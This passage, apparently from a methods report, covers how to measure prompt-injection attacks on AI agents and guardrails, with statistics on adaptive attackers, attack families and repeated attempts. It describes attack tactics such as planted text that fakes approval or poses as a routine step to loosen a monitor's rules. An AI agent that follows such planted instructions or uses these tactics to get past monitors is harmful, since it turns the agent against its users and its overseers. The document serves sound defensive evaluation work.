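Ma and colleagues wanted an attacker that other testers could afford to run. Theirs gets six iterations per goal. In each iteration, a language model reads a leaderboard of the five best attacks so far, diagnoses why they did or didn't work, and writes one new attack. The model is told about the general kinds of guardrail that exist, but not which one it faces or what the user requested. Six iterations can still require dozens of agent runs, because each attack is run against every user request that would lead the agent to the planted text.

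With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attacker succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time, compared with 0% for AgentDojo's static attack. Against DataFilter, a model that deletes planted instructions, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. This attacker succeeded less often against guardrails that restrict actions. CaMeL, which plans from the user's request alone and checks where each argument came from, stayed at 0%, but the agent finished only 26% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 67% without a guardrail. ROPE, which Ma and several of the same colleagues designed, blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text. The adaptive attack succeeded against it 4.4% of the time, and the static attack 6.4%.

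An adaptive attack can score below a static one here because Ma and colleagues required every reported attack to be new. A real attacker would keep an old attack that worked better, so a realistic estimate should use the better of the two attacks for each goal.

The user's request also made a large difference. Some requests leave the choice of action to the text the agent reads, as if Ruth told her assistant to do whatever her inbox required. Against PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 54% of those cases and in 17% of cases where the request specified the action and its details. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference is plausible because planted text that looks like an ordinary task gives a detector little to find.

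All three teams tested PIGuard on AgentDojo with a Gemini 2.5 model as the agent, and their results differ widely:

| Test | What the attacker sees | Budget | What the rate counts | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | The agent's output and the detector's score | 800 attempts per scenario | Scenarios with at least one bypass | 0% | 71% |
| He and colleagues | The agent's output and the guardrail's decisions | 200 attempts per scenario | Scenarios with at least one bypass | 4.9% | 52.5% |
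| Ma and colleagues | The number of successes | Six iterations per goal | Cases in which the final attack worked | 0% | 4.6% |

The table can't isolate the effect of any one setting, because Nasr and colleagues used the larger Pro model, the other two teams used Flash, and the teams drew different samples of tasks. The difference in counting methods probably explains a good part of the gap. The first two rates count a scenario as a success for the attacker if any one of several hundred attempts succeeds, while the third measures how often one finished attack works across different requests. Seeing only the 4.6% reported for PIGuard under adaptive attack would give a very different impression from seeing only the 71%.

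### Strong guardrail or weak attacker

Progent is a monitor that checks each tool call against rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as tool results come in, which makes that model an obvious target. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on it. The planted text presents the attacker's action as a routine step that someone has already approved, to try to get the model to add the action to the rules. The researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo and repeated the test three times.

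| Simulated workplace | No guardrail, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack designed to beat Progent did worse on average than the standard one. This may mean that Progent resists adaptive attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues warn against a strong conclusion because the attack itself may have been poor. Its softer wording, meant to influence the rule-writing model, may also have made the agent less likely to act. The attack was adaptive only in that its designers knew the guardrail. They wrote a single template by hand, and it did not change after a block.

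Narisetty and colleagues ran the standard attack on the unguarded agent but report no such run for the adaptive attack, though that would be the most useful comparison. Without it, the adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate against Progent doesn't show how much the guardrail prevented. If the attack had succeeded in 3% of cases without a guardrail, it would have been nearly useless from the start and Progent would have prevented almost nothing. If it had succeeded in 25%, Progent would have stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that otherwise worked.

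Ma and colleagues did make this comparison on GPT-4o-mini, where their attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a guardrail and in 7.7% with Progent. This is better evidence for Progent, because the same attacker with the same budget broke the unguarded agent about half the time. However, to save money they let the attacker practise against a version of Progent that used a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test, so the 7.7% is probably too low. On a second, more open-ended benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 59.1% to 12.7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7%.

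### A positive control for the attacker

The run without the guardrail checks that the harness can record a bypass. An adaptive attacker also needs its own positive control, a run with the same settings and budget against a target known to be breakable. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the guardrail under test is very little evidence that the guardrail works.

The unguarded agent is the simplest such target. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no guardrail, so its 0% success rate against the guarded versions doesn't show that the guardrails worked. The search attacker's success rate was 75% on the same unguarded model and 47% with marking, which allows a comparison. Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of cases without a guardrail, so the low rates for guarded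 versions of that agent can't be credited to the guardrails.

An attacker can beat an unguarded agent through persuasion alone. A weak guardrail tests whether it can also get past a defense. He et al. used MELON as the weak guardrail, and their attacker broke it in 50 of 61 scenarios within 200 attempts, half of them within about ten. The same attacker then broke AttriGuard in four scenarios. The MELON result shows that the attacker worked and could learn within 200 attempts, but a different attacker might still find a weakness in AttriGuard that this one missed.

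If no suitable weak guardrail exists, a tester can make one by planting a known hole. In Ruth's firm, the tester could add one outside address to the address book, leave a trace of it where the attacker might look, and see whether the attacker finds it within its budget. If the attacker misses it, its failure to find other holes is weak evidence that there are none. The planted hole should resemble the weaknesses the tester is worried about, because an attacker that is good at rewording messages may be bad at finding addresses.

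The choice of attacking model can also decide whether the control succeeds. A model with strong safety training may refuse to write attacks, much as a provider's filter stopped the simulated customer in the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, and its refusals would look like successes for the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning attacker from a model without safety training. Among models that cooperate, the choice may matter less. When Ma and colleagues swapped the model that writes the attacks, success against PIGuard ranged only from 24.9% to 28.0%. The attack method made more difference. With the same number of agent runs, the best of four earlier methods reached 18.1%. Two of those methods rely on reinforcement learning, and they improved against nearly every guardrail when Ma and colleagues gave them their usual, longer training. A method can therefore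 look weak merely because it was trained too little.

The control has to use the same target model as the test, because an attacker's failure to break one model is poor evidence that it would fail against another. Leong found that defences inside the prompt worked on some models and not on others, and that an adaptive attacker got past them on the vulnerable models.

Leong also tested an external monitor that admits only signed records and limits each deletion to the scope of a token. In 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside a token's scope disappeared. Leong describes these trials as a check that fixed code works as designed, not an estimate of how the monitor would perform against an adaptive attacker. Of the 1,350 trials, 750 ended before any model ran. When the attack came through a party that held a valid token, it deleted files inside the permitted scope in 31 of 42 trials.

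The same gap appears in the other studies. Every attack that bypassed AttriGuard had a goal that could pass as part of the user's task, and Narisetty and colleagues propose testing attacks that use only authorised actions next. If every goal in a test requires a forbidden call, a deterministic monitor can block every attack, however capable the attacker is. The attacker therefore needs some goals that it could reach through permitted calls, such as putting the wrong delivery day in Ruth's confirmation.

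### Adapting during the test or beforehand

An attacker can also do all its learning before the test begins. Ma and colleagues released a library of finished attacks, each produced by running their loop against a particular model and guardrail. Another tester can replay those attacks without running the loop again. Every guardrail then gets the same inputs, which makes comparisons easier, and a developer can check that an old weakness hasn't returned.

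Against a new guardrail, however, the replayed library is a static attack, made up of texts that worked against earlier targets. If a developer retrains a detector on the library and then replays the same texts, the success rate may well fall to zero because the detector now recognises them. Ma and colleagues point out that their loop would then start again and search for texts that the retrained detector misses. A success rate of zero on the replay means that the developer has fixed the known cases, but they would have to run the loop again to learn how hard it is to find others.

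An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning writes a new text for each case, but once training has ended, it no longer learns from what the guardrail does. The test report should state when the learning took place, against which target, and how many attempts it used. An attack that succeeds on its first try in the test may have taken several hundred tries to develop, and a per-attempt success rate would not count those earlier tries.

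## Grouping attacks into families

An attacker who finds a message that works can usually write a dozen variants of it. A tester who counts each variant as a separate attack may report hundreds of attacks after trying only one idea. Testers therefore group attacks that rely on the same idea, but differ in wording or detail, into *families*. Grouping also shows a developer where a guardrail fails. For example, every successful attack on Gemini in AttriGuard's tests had the same kind of goal, which the overall rate doesn't show.

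### What counts as a family

Besides the idea behind an attack, a tester can group by the channel it enters through, the tool it targets or the harm it aims at. Suppose Ruth's assistant can also read attachments and shared documents and delete files, and a tester has written six attacks against it:

| Attack | Idea | Channel | Tool | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False claim of approval | Email text | `send_email` | Payroll file leaves the firm |
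| 2 | False claim of approval | Attachment | `send_email` | Payroll file leaves the firm |
| 3 | False claim of approval | Shared document | `delete_file` | Order records lost |
| 4 | False claim of approval | Email text | `send_email` | Timber arrives on the wrong day |
| 5 | Disguise as a routine step | Attachment | `send_email` | Timber arrives on the wrong day |
| 6 | Disguise as a routine step | Shared document | `delete_file` | Order records lost |

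Grouping these six attacks by idea gives two families, one with four attacks and one with two, while grouping them by channel gives three families of two. "We tested three families" therefore means little unless the tester says how the attacks were grouped. Grouping by both idea and harm gives six possible families, and the tester has tried five. The untried family disguises the theft of the payroll file as a routine step, and grouping by idea or channel alone would not reveal that gap.

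The most useful grouping depends on what the guardrail examines. A detector reads text, so the idea and the channel matter. For a deterministic monitor, attacks 1 and 2 count as one test if they lead to the same call. Attacks 1 and 4 share an idea, a channel and a tool, but the address-book rule stops only attack 1, because attack 4 sends a message to the timber supplier.

Published tests group attacks differently. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups them mainly by channel: the user's own request, outside content, the agent's memory, or an installed skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads). *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) groups them by idea, using a program that matches each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts malicious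 skills into six families and 21 sub-categories, based partly on how a skill misleads the agent and partly on the harm it does. It puts faked approvals in one family and access to secrets in another, so an attack that fakes an approval to read a password could belong to either.

### Average, random-choice and best-family rates

Suppose a tester tries six attack families against a guardrail and finds bypass rates of 50%, 20%, 4%, 4%, 0% and 0%. The tester can summarize these results in three ways, each useful for a different question.

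- The *average over families* gives each family equal weight: (50 + 20 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 13%.
- The *random-choice rate* is the bypass rate per attempt of an attacker who picks a family at random each time. It is the sum of each family's rate times the probability of picking that family. With equal probabilities it is also 13%. An attacker who picks each of the first two families 40% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time gets 28.4%.
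- The *best-family rate* is the rate of an attacker who knows which family works best and uses only that one, here 50%.

An attacker that learns from blocked attempts may begin near the random-choice rate and move towards the best-family rate, so an average of 13% can greatly understate the risk. A tester could also lower the average to 6.5% by adding six families of attacks that never succeed, even though the guardrail would be no stronger and the best-family rate would still be 50%.

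The best-family rate depends on how finely the tester divides the attacks. The 50% family might consist of two equally common variants, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time. Splitting them raises the best-family rate to 90%. A report that gives every family's rate and number of attempts lets readers regroup the results and see whether the worst figure is based on only a few attempts.

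Many studies instead report the attack success rate over all attempts. This pooled rate gives more weight to families with more attempts, so it can mislead when the conditions being compared have different mixes of families. Bhatti and Vaddina (*False Floors*, 2026) found an example in published AgentDojo results for GPT-4o. One defence appeared to raise the pooled rate to 41.7%, because the defended runs covered a single attack family while the undefended runs covered all fifteen. Within that family, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time without a defence, and every defence lowered the rate, the strongest to 6.8%.

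### Why the best family looks better than it is

In a small test, the highest observed bypass rate of any attack family reflects both that family's effectiveness and chance. Suppose all six families have a true bypass rate of 10% and the tester makes ten attempts with each. Some families will have no successes and others two or three. On average, the highest of the six observed rates will be about 23%, more than double the true rate. The exaggeration grows with more families or fewer attempts per family.

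Yang and colleagues made such a selection for their collection of malicious skills, keeping a skill only if an automated judge confirmed that its attack had succeeded. When they replayed the test attacks on an agent running the model GLM-5 without a guardrail, only 48% succeeded in one test set and 61% in the other. Some of the original successes were judging errors, and others were probably attacks that work only some of the time and happened to work during the selection.

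The tester can fix this by choosing the family on one set of runs and scoring it on another. In the example with six equal families, the tester would pick whichever did best in the first ten attempts, then run it again. The second set of runs played no part in the choice, so its average result is the true 10%.

When the families differ, a small first set may lead the tester to pick the wrong one, and the second score will then fall below the best family's true rate. That score still describes an attacker who has had that much practice. The practice attempts count towards the attacker's budget.

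Bhatti and Vaddina (October 2026) applied this method to attack templates, the fixed wordings that surround a planted instruction. They used published records of agents that had encountered malicious skills, with several reruns of each case. Their simulated attacker knows which model it faces and tries to keep the model from noticing the attack. It picks the template that the model flags least often on half of the reruns, and Bhatti and Vaddina score that choice on the other half. Switching from the attacker's starting template to the chosen one reduced the share of episodes in which GPT-5.4 flagged the planted content from 22.6% to 3.0%. The rates for the other four models did not change, because the starting template was already the one they flagged least.

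This result measures how often attacks were recognized, not how often they got through. Attacks succeeded in 63.1% of the episodes without a flag and in 0.4% of those with one, which suggests that fewer flags could mean more successful attacks. However, one automated judge assigned both labels in a single step, which may account for part of that gap. Whether the chosen templates also raised attack success depended on how Bhatti and Vaddina weighted the different set-ups. The attacker could choose from only three to six published templates per model, so one that could search for new attacks might have done better.

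### Whether protection carries over to new attacks

Rerunning the same attacks checks whether a result was due to chance, but it doesn't show how a guardrail will handle attacks unlike those its developers saw. To measure that, the tester has to hold out new tasks or whole attack families from development.

Another experiment by Bhatti and Vaddina shows how much this choice can matter. They used one part of HELM Safety, a set of harmful requests to chat models, to pick the safest model from a pool, then compared it on the rest with the model that turned out to be safest there. The model picked in advance gave harmful answers 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often when they split the requests at random, and 4.5 to 11.3 points more often when they held out whole categories of request. Only three of the seven safety datasets they examined met the criterion they had set in advance for this effect.

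Ruan and colleagues held out tasks when they tested HARD, a defence that revises itself, in August 2026. A language model reads transcripts of failed runs, most of which are successful attacks, and edits the defence to prevent similar failures. The model can edit a written policy that the agent reads, a gate of fixed rules that checks tool calls, or both. The attacks below spread a harmful request over several turns that each look harmless.

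| Version | Attacks used to develop the defence | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 36.6% | 28.9% or 30.9% (two runs) |
| Gate only | 23.2% | 26.5% |
| Policy only | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.3% | 12.1% |

The gate grew to 97 rules and prevented over a third of the successes among the attacks it had learned from, but at most about one in seven among the held-out attacks. Its rules describe forbidden calls, and an attack can reach the same goal with a call that none of them describes. In one case, the attacker rewrote a forbidden command in another form, and none of the 18 rules the combined version had at that stage matched it. An allow-list is less vulnerable to this problem. For example, the address-book rule in Ruth's firm refuses an unknown address whether or not anyone has seen it in an attack.

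The policy carried over better, probably because it states general principles instead of particular commands. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the combined version did worse than the policy alone on held-out attacks because the gate took over many of the failures the policy would have learned from. The samples are too small to settle this. The percentages fit sets of 82 and 83 tasks, so 12.1% and 4.8% would be ten and four successful attacks, from a single evaluation. The held-out tasks also came from the same category as the others, so they can't show how HARD would handle an unfamiliar family.

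Yang and colleagues held out whole families of attacks. Their guardrail, SkillSonar, is a skill: a written policy that the agent must consult before it acts. An automated search revised the policy using 95 attacks from four families and never used the other two. They first replayed fixed attacks, then reran the attacker against the finished guardrail, with three rounds to refine its attacks based on its failures. They gave the attacker the same budget against an agent with no guardrail.

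| Family | Used to develop SkillSonar | Fixed attacks: no guardrail → SkillSonar | Rerun attacker: no guardrail → SkillSonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification integrity (a skill misdescribes itself) | Yes | 41.2% → 5.9% | 53.3% → 43.3% |
| Resource and reliability | Yes | 61.3% → 11.3% | 45.0% → 26.7% |
| Operational side effects | Yes | 36.7% → 18.3% | 31.1% → 13.3% |
| Execution safety | Yes | 48.6% → 5.7% | 33.3% → 10.0% |
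| Capability control | No | 59.4% → 14.5% | 55.0% → 26.7% |
| Privacy and data flow | No | 67.7% → 6.2% | 43.3% → 8.3% |

With fixed attacks, SkillSonar's protection carried over well to both held-out families. With the rerun attacker, its protection no longer depended on whether a family had been in the training data. It still removed about four fifths of the successful attacks in privacy and data flow, a held-out family, but less than a fifth in specification integrity, which had supplied training examples. Specification integrity had one of the lowest attack success rates with fixed attacks and the highest with the rerun attacker, so a tester who replayed only the fixed attacks would have considered it nearly solved.

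A likely reason is that SkillSonar judges each action partly from the skill's own instructions, and attacks in this family falsify those instructions. The published percentages are consistent with 15 attacks for each of the 21 sub-categories, or 60 for specification integrity. If those counts are right, the drop from 53.3% to 43.3% means 26 successes instead of 32, a difference chance could easily produce. SkillSonar may not have helped at all against that family once the attacker adapted.

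With SkillSonar in place, the rerun attacker succeeded in 22.9% of all attacks. Its success rate averaged 21.4% across the six families and was 43.3% in the family where it succeeded most often. The 43.3% may be somewhat too high because it comes from the same runs used to identify that family.

### Whether trained attackers narrow to fewer families

In November 2026, Tava examined whether an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would explore many families by itself, as testers who want broad coverage might hope. The study used chat models. One open model learned to write messages to get a second model to answer harmful requests, while the second model learned to refuse. The attacker wrote 16 messages for each request and earned a reward only for success, not for variety.

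Tava measured variety as the average distance between messages written for the same request, using a numerical representation in which similar texts lie close together. In three training runs, this distance fell to between 61% and 63% of its original value. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the attacker's first message succeeded against the original, untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the drop in variety occurred because the messages grew longer, and longer messages tend to lie closer together. Among messages of similar length, the distance fell to about 70% of its original value.

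The number of families did not shrink as consistently as the variety of wording. Presenting the request as fiction or a thought experiment accounted for 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% late, but that family's share at the end of the three runs was 79%, 63% and 32%. In the third run, four families each had between 17% and 32% of the successes, even though the wording had narrowed as much as in the other two. An attacker can therefore repeat similar wording within each family while still using several families.

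No person checked these automated labels, and Tava decided to stop training after seeing intermediate results, so the narrowing may look more certain than it is. The attacks also involved no tools. Still, a tester who trains an attacker against a guardrail should count its attempts by family and train it more than once, since separate runs may end with different mixtures of families.

If a guardrail blocks every attack, an attacker that learns only from successes has nothing to learn from. It will keep using the attack families its original model tended to use, so a count of zero successes is little evidence that the guardrail would block other families.

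### Families nobody has tried

The rates of the tested families can't reveal how a guardrail would handle an untested one. Under some conditions, though, a tester can estimate how often untested families would turn up. The method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If *n* is the number of attempts and *f*₁ is the number of families that appear exactly once among them, then

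probability that the next attempt belongs to an unseen family ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

To see why, we can remove one attempt from the sample. Its family will be missing from the rest only if that attempt was the family's sole example. The share of attempts for which this is true, *f*₁ / *n*, estimates how often one more attempt would belong to a new family.

Suppose Ruth's firm has collected 200 malicious messages from unconnected senders. Four families account for 120, 50, 20 and 6 of them, and four more have one message each. The estimate is 4/200, so about 2% of future messages should belong to a family that the firm hasn't seen. The guardrail may stop some of those messages, so 2% is not a bypass rate. If it stopped none, new families would add about two percentage points to the bypass rate per message.

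Software testers use the same reasoning in fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. They treat each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a family. Suppose 10,000 random inputs cause no crash, and 30 of them each follow a path that no other input followed. The chance that the next input makes the program behave in a new way is then about 0.3%. A crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one, the *residual risk*, is at most about 0.3%.

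The estimate assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of families. An attacker who changes tactics breaks that assumption. If the stranger sends Ruth's assistant 100 messages from one family and the guardrail blocks them all, the estimate is zero because no family has appeared exactly once. But those 100 failures give the stranger a reason to try something else, so the next message may well belong to a new family. Fuzzers that build new inputs from their most promising earlier ones cause a similar problem, because the mixture of inputs changes during the test.

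A planned test suite also violates the assumption. Yang and colleagues' attacker produced dozens of attacks for each of six families. No family appears exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, but only because they chose the families in advance. The estimate also depends on how the tester groups the attacks. For the six attacks on Ruth's assistant, the formula gives 0% if the tester groups them by idea and 67% if by idea and harm together.

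For an attacker who adapts, the tester can replace the estimate with a stated assumption. Let *r* be the bypass rate in the tested families and *u* the share of attempts that fall outside them. If every attempt outside them succeeds, the overall rate is (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*. With *r* at 13% and *u* at 5%, the overall rate is about 17%. With no bypasses in the tested families, it is still 5%, and testing more attempts within those families will not lower it.

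## How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, however the others went, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The share of campaigns with at least one bypass is therefore

ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a *p* = 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that the attacker neither learns nor runs out of attempts.

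If an attacker only resends the same message, a tester can estimate ASR@10 from a single batch of attempts instead of running separate ten-attempt campaigns. Suppose the tester sends the stranger's message to Ruth's assistant 200 times and it works three times. Ten attempts picked at random from those 200 would miss all three successes with probability (190 × 189 × 188) / (200 × 199 × 198), or 85.7%, so ASR@10 is about 14.3%. The tester repeats this for each task and averages the results. This method fails for an attacker that learns, because the order of the attempts then matters.

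### Easy and hard tasks

If attacks succeed with probability 0.5 per attempt on 10% of tasks and never succeed on the rest, the mean success rate is still 5%, but ASR@10 is only about 10%. After a few attempts, attacks have succeeded on nearly all the vulnerable tasks, and more attempts on the other tasks don't help. Repeated successes on the same task raise the mean but not ASR@*k*, so for a given mean, more variation between tasks lowers ASR@*k*.

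The *beta-binomial model* describes this variation with two numbers, α and β. Each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with mean α / (α + β). Attempts on the same task are independent. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the model to repeated attacks on chat models. Averaging over tasks gives

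ASR@*k* = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *k* − 1) / (α + β + *k* − 1)].

For large *k*, the share of tasks that survive shrinks roughly in proportion to *k* raised to the power −α. A small α means that many tasks have a success probability close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. All four populations below have a mean of 5%:

| Success probabilities across tasks | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
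|---|---|---|
| 5% for every task | 40% | 99% |
| Beta, α = 1 and β = 19 | 34% | 84% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 and β = 1.9 | 19% | 34% |
| 50% for a tenth of tasks, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

Feng and colleagues estimate α and β by running the same number of attempts on every task and finding the values that make the observed success counts most likely. Treating each task's observed rate as its true rate would be less accurate, because a task with a true success rate of 3% will usually have no successes in ten attempts.

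### Official and laboratory figures

The *Technical Blog* of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then the US AI Safety Institute, describes an early official test of repeated attacks, from January 2025. Staff tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo with five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to an unknown recipient. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25.

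Anthropic now publishes such figures for its new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or 15 attempts. The test uses 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, which the security firm Gray Swan collected in 28 scenarios. In a second test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three data points from a Gray Swan benchmark. The simple formula in the table starts from the published rate per attempt.

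| Source and model | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Simple formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
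| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, as expected when some tasks are much easier than others. The gap is smallest where both rates are low, because few tasks then succeed twice.

A beta distribution fitted to the first two figures for Opus 4.5 predicts a success rate of about 85% at 100 attempts, still far above the observed 63%. A cruder model with two groups of cases fits better. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of cases and no chance on the other 37%, the predicted rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three points can't prove that any case is unbreakable, but they suggest that these attacks hardly ever work on some cases.

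The coding test shows how far the success rate per attempt can differ from the share of scenarios broken at least once. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. With a detector added, the figures fell to 0.18% and four scenarios. For Claude Mythos 5, the same detector lowered the rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. That rise may be chance, but a report that gave only one measure would not have shown that the two moved in opposite directions.

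These tests don't show what an attacker could learn about Opus 5 itself, because the 1,130 attacks were a fixed pool and the coding attacker had trained against earlier models in the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt-injection tests. VentureBeat found no figures for repeated attempts in OpenAI's card for the older GPT-5.2.

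### Resending, rewording and changing the attack

Ten attempts can mean one message sent ten times, ten wordings of one idea, or ten different ideas. Resending the same message helps only if the outcome is partly random, as it can be with a language model, which may respond differently each time. Against a deterministic monitor, resending helps only if the model then proposes a different call.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) defines ASR@(*N*, *M*) as the attack success rate with *N* rewordings of a prompt and *M* responses to each. If a fifth of the possible wordings work half the time and the rest never work, an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times has about a 20% chance of succeeding, because repeating a wording that never works doesn't help. An attacker who sends ten different wordings once each has about a 65% chance. Both make ten attempts, with an average success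 rate of 10% per attempt.

Changing the approach can help an attacker when rewording the same attack would not. In CAISI's January 2025 work, the strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time against the tested model in one simulated workplace. A red team then developed attacks for that model that succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks the team had not practised on.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) examined what an adaptive attacker changes between attempts. The agents it tests use mock versions of workplace services such as Gmail and Salesforce. A language model writes the planted text, and after a failure it reads a judge's verdict and writes a new version. In a pilot with up to three attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, the first attempt succeeded in 92 of 107 scenarios. In 60% of the other 15, the attacker made a substantial change between attempts, such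 as a new cover story in a different kind of document. In 27%, the attacker only paraphrased, because the agent never called the tool that the attack needed. In the remaining 13%, the agent never read the planted text, so the attacker got no useful feedback. Retries of that last kind fail the validity conditions for an attempt and shouldn't count towards *k*.

They then compared three conditions in 96 scenarios to separate the effect of repetition from that of adaptation: one attempt, three attempts with the same text, and three attempts with a text revised after each failure. The rates include attacks that only partly succeeded.

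| What the attacker alters | Scenarios | One attempt | Same text, three attempts | Revised text, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the agent's reply | 40 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| The content of a message or record | 34 | 47.1% | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| The recipient or destination | 22 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| All | 96 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 77.1% |

Repetition alone added 13.6 percentage points, less than the rise to 91% that the simple formula predicted. Many of the texts that failed once were therefore likely to keep failing. This is clearest for links, where two more attempts with the same text broke only one more scenario. Revising the text added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +21, so the true gain could be zero. When the planted texts contained more explicit instructions, the gain from revising shrank to about four points.

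Repetition also multiplies scoring errors. If a scorer wrongly reports a bypass in 1% of attempts, a campaign of 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which chat models were sent the same unchanged requests many times. The attack appeared to succeed on 100% of requests when the scorer checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% when people read them informally. For an agent, checking the attack's effect in the environment avoids most of this problem.

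### Probabilities that change during a campaign

For an attacker that learns, the single *p* gives way to a series of probabilities. Let *h*ₜ be the probability that attempt *t* succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Statisticians call this the *hazard*. A campaign fails only if every attempt fails, so

ASR@*k* = 1 − ∏(1 − *h*ₜ), with the product taken over attempts 1 to *k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding after the earlier ones fail, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding within five attempts. If the attacker learns enough to double that chance each time, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the chance of succeeding within five attempts is 28%. A tester who measured only the first attempt would see no difference between the two attackers.

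To estimate *h*ₜ, the tester divides the number of campaigns that first succeed at attempt *t* by the number that reached attempt *t* without success. In AgentRedBench's main test, eight models each faced 215 scenarios, with up to five attempts at each. Of the 1,017 successful attacks, 64.8% worked on the first attempt and 82.0% within two. If all the unsuccessful campaigns used all five attempts, the hazard was about 38% on the first attempt, 16% on the second and 7% on each of the last three.

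A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces that falling hazard even when the attacker does not change. In the example where a tenth of tasks are vulnerable and each attempt on them succeeds half the time, the hazard is 5% on the first attempt, 2.6% on the second and 1.4% on the third, because each round removes half of the remaining vulnerable tasks. In the beta-binomial model, the hazard on attempt *t* is α / (α + β + *t* − 1). AgentRedBench's campaigns mixed easy and hard cases, since overall success rates ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. A falling hazard is therefore compatible with an attacker that learns a good deal, learns nothing, or runs out of ideas.

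A rising hazard is more informative, because a mixture of tasks with fixed probabilities can't produce one. A level hazard also suggests learning if the tasks are known to differ in difficulty, because the hazard would otherwise fall as the easy tasks dropped out. Neither pattern proves learning, since the attacker may save its best attacks for last, or earlier messages may stay in the agent's memory and make it more likely to comply with the sender. The tester can check by running many campaigns on one task, which removes the mixture of tasks, or by comparing the attacker with one that resends the same attack, as Dingeto and Leeney did.

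*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, gives the attacker up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the defending model's earlier responses and can change tactics, while the defender starts afresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted and 8.3–19.0% when all 15 did.

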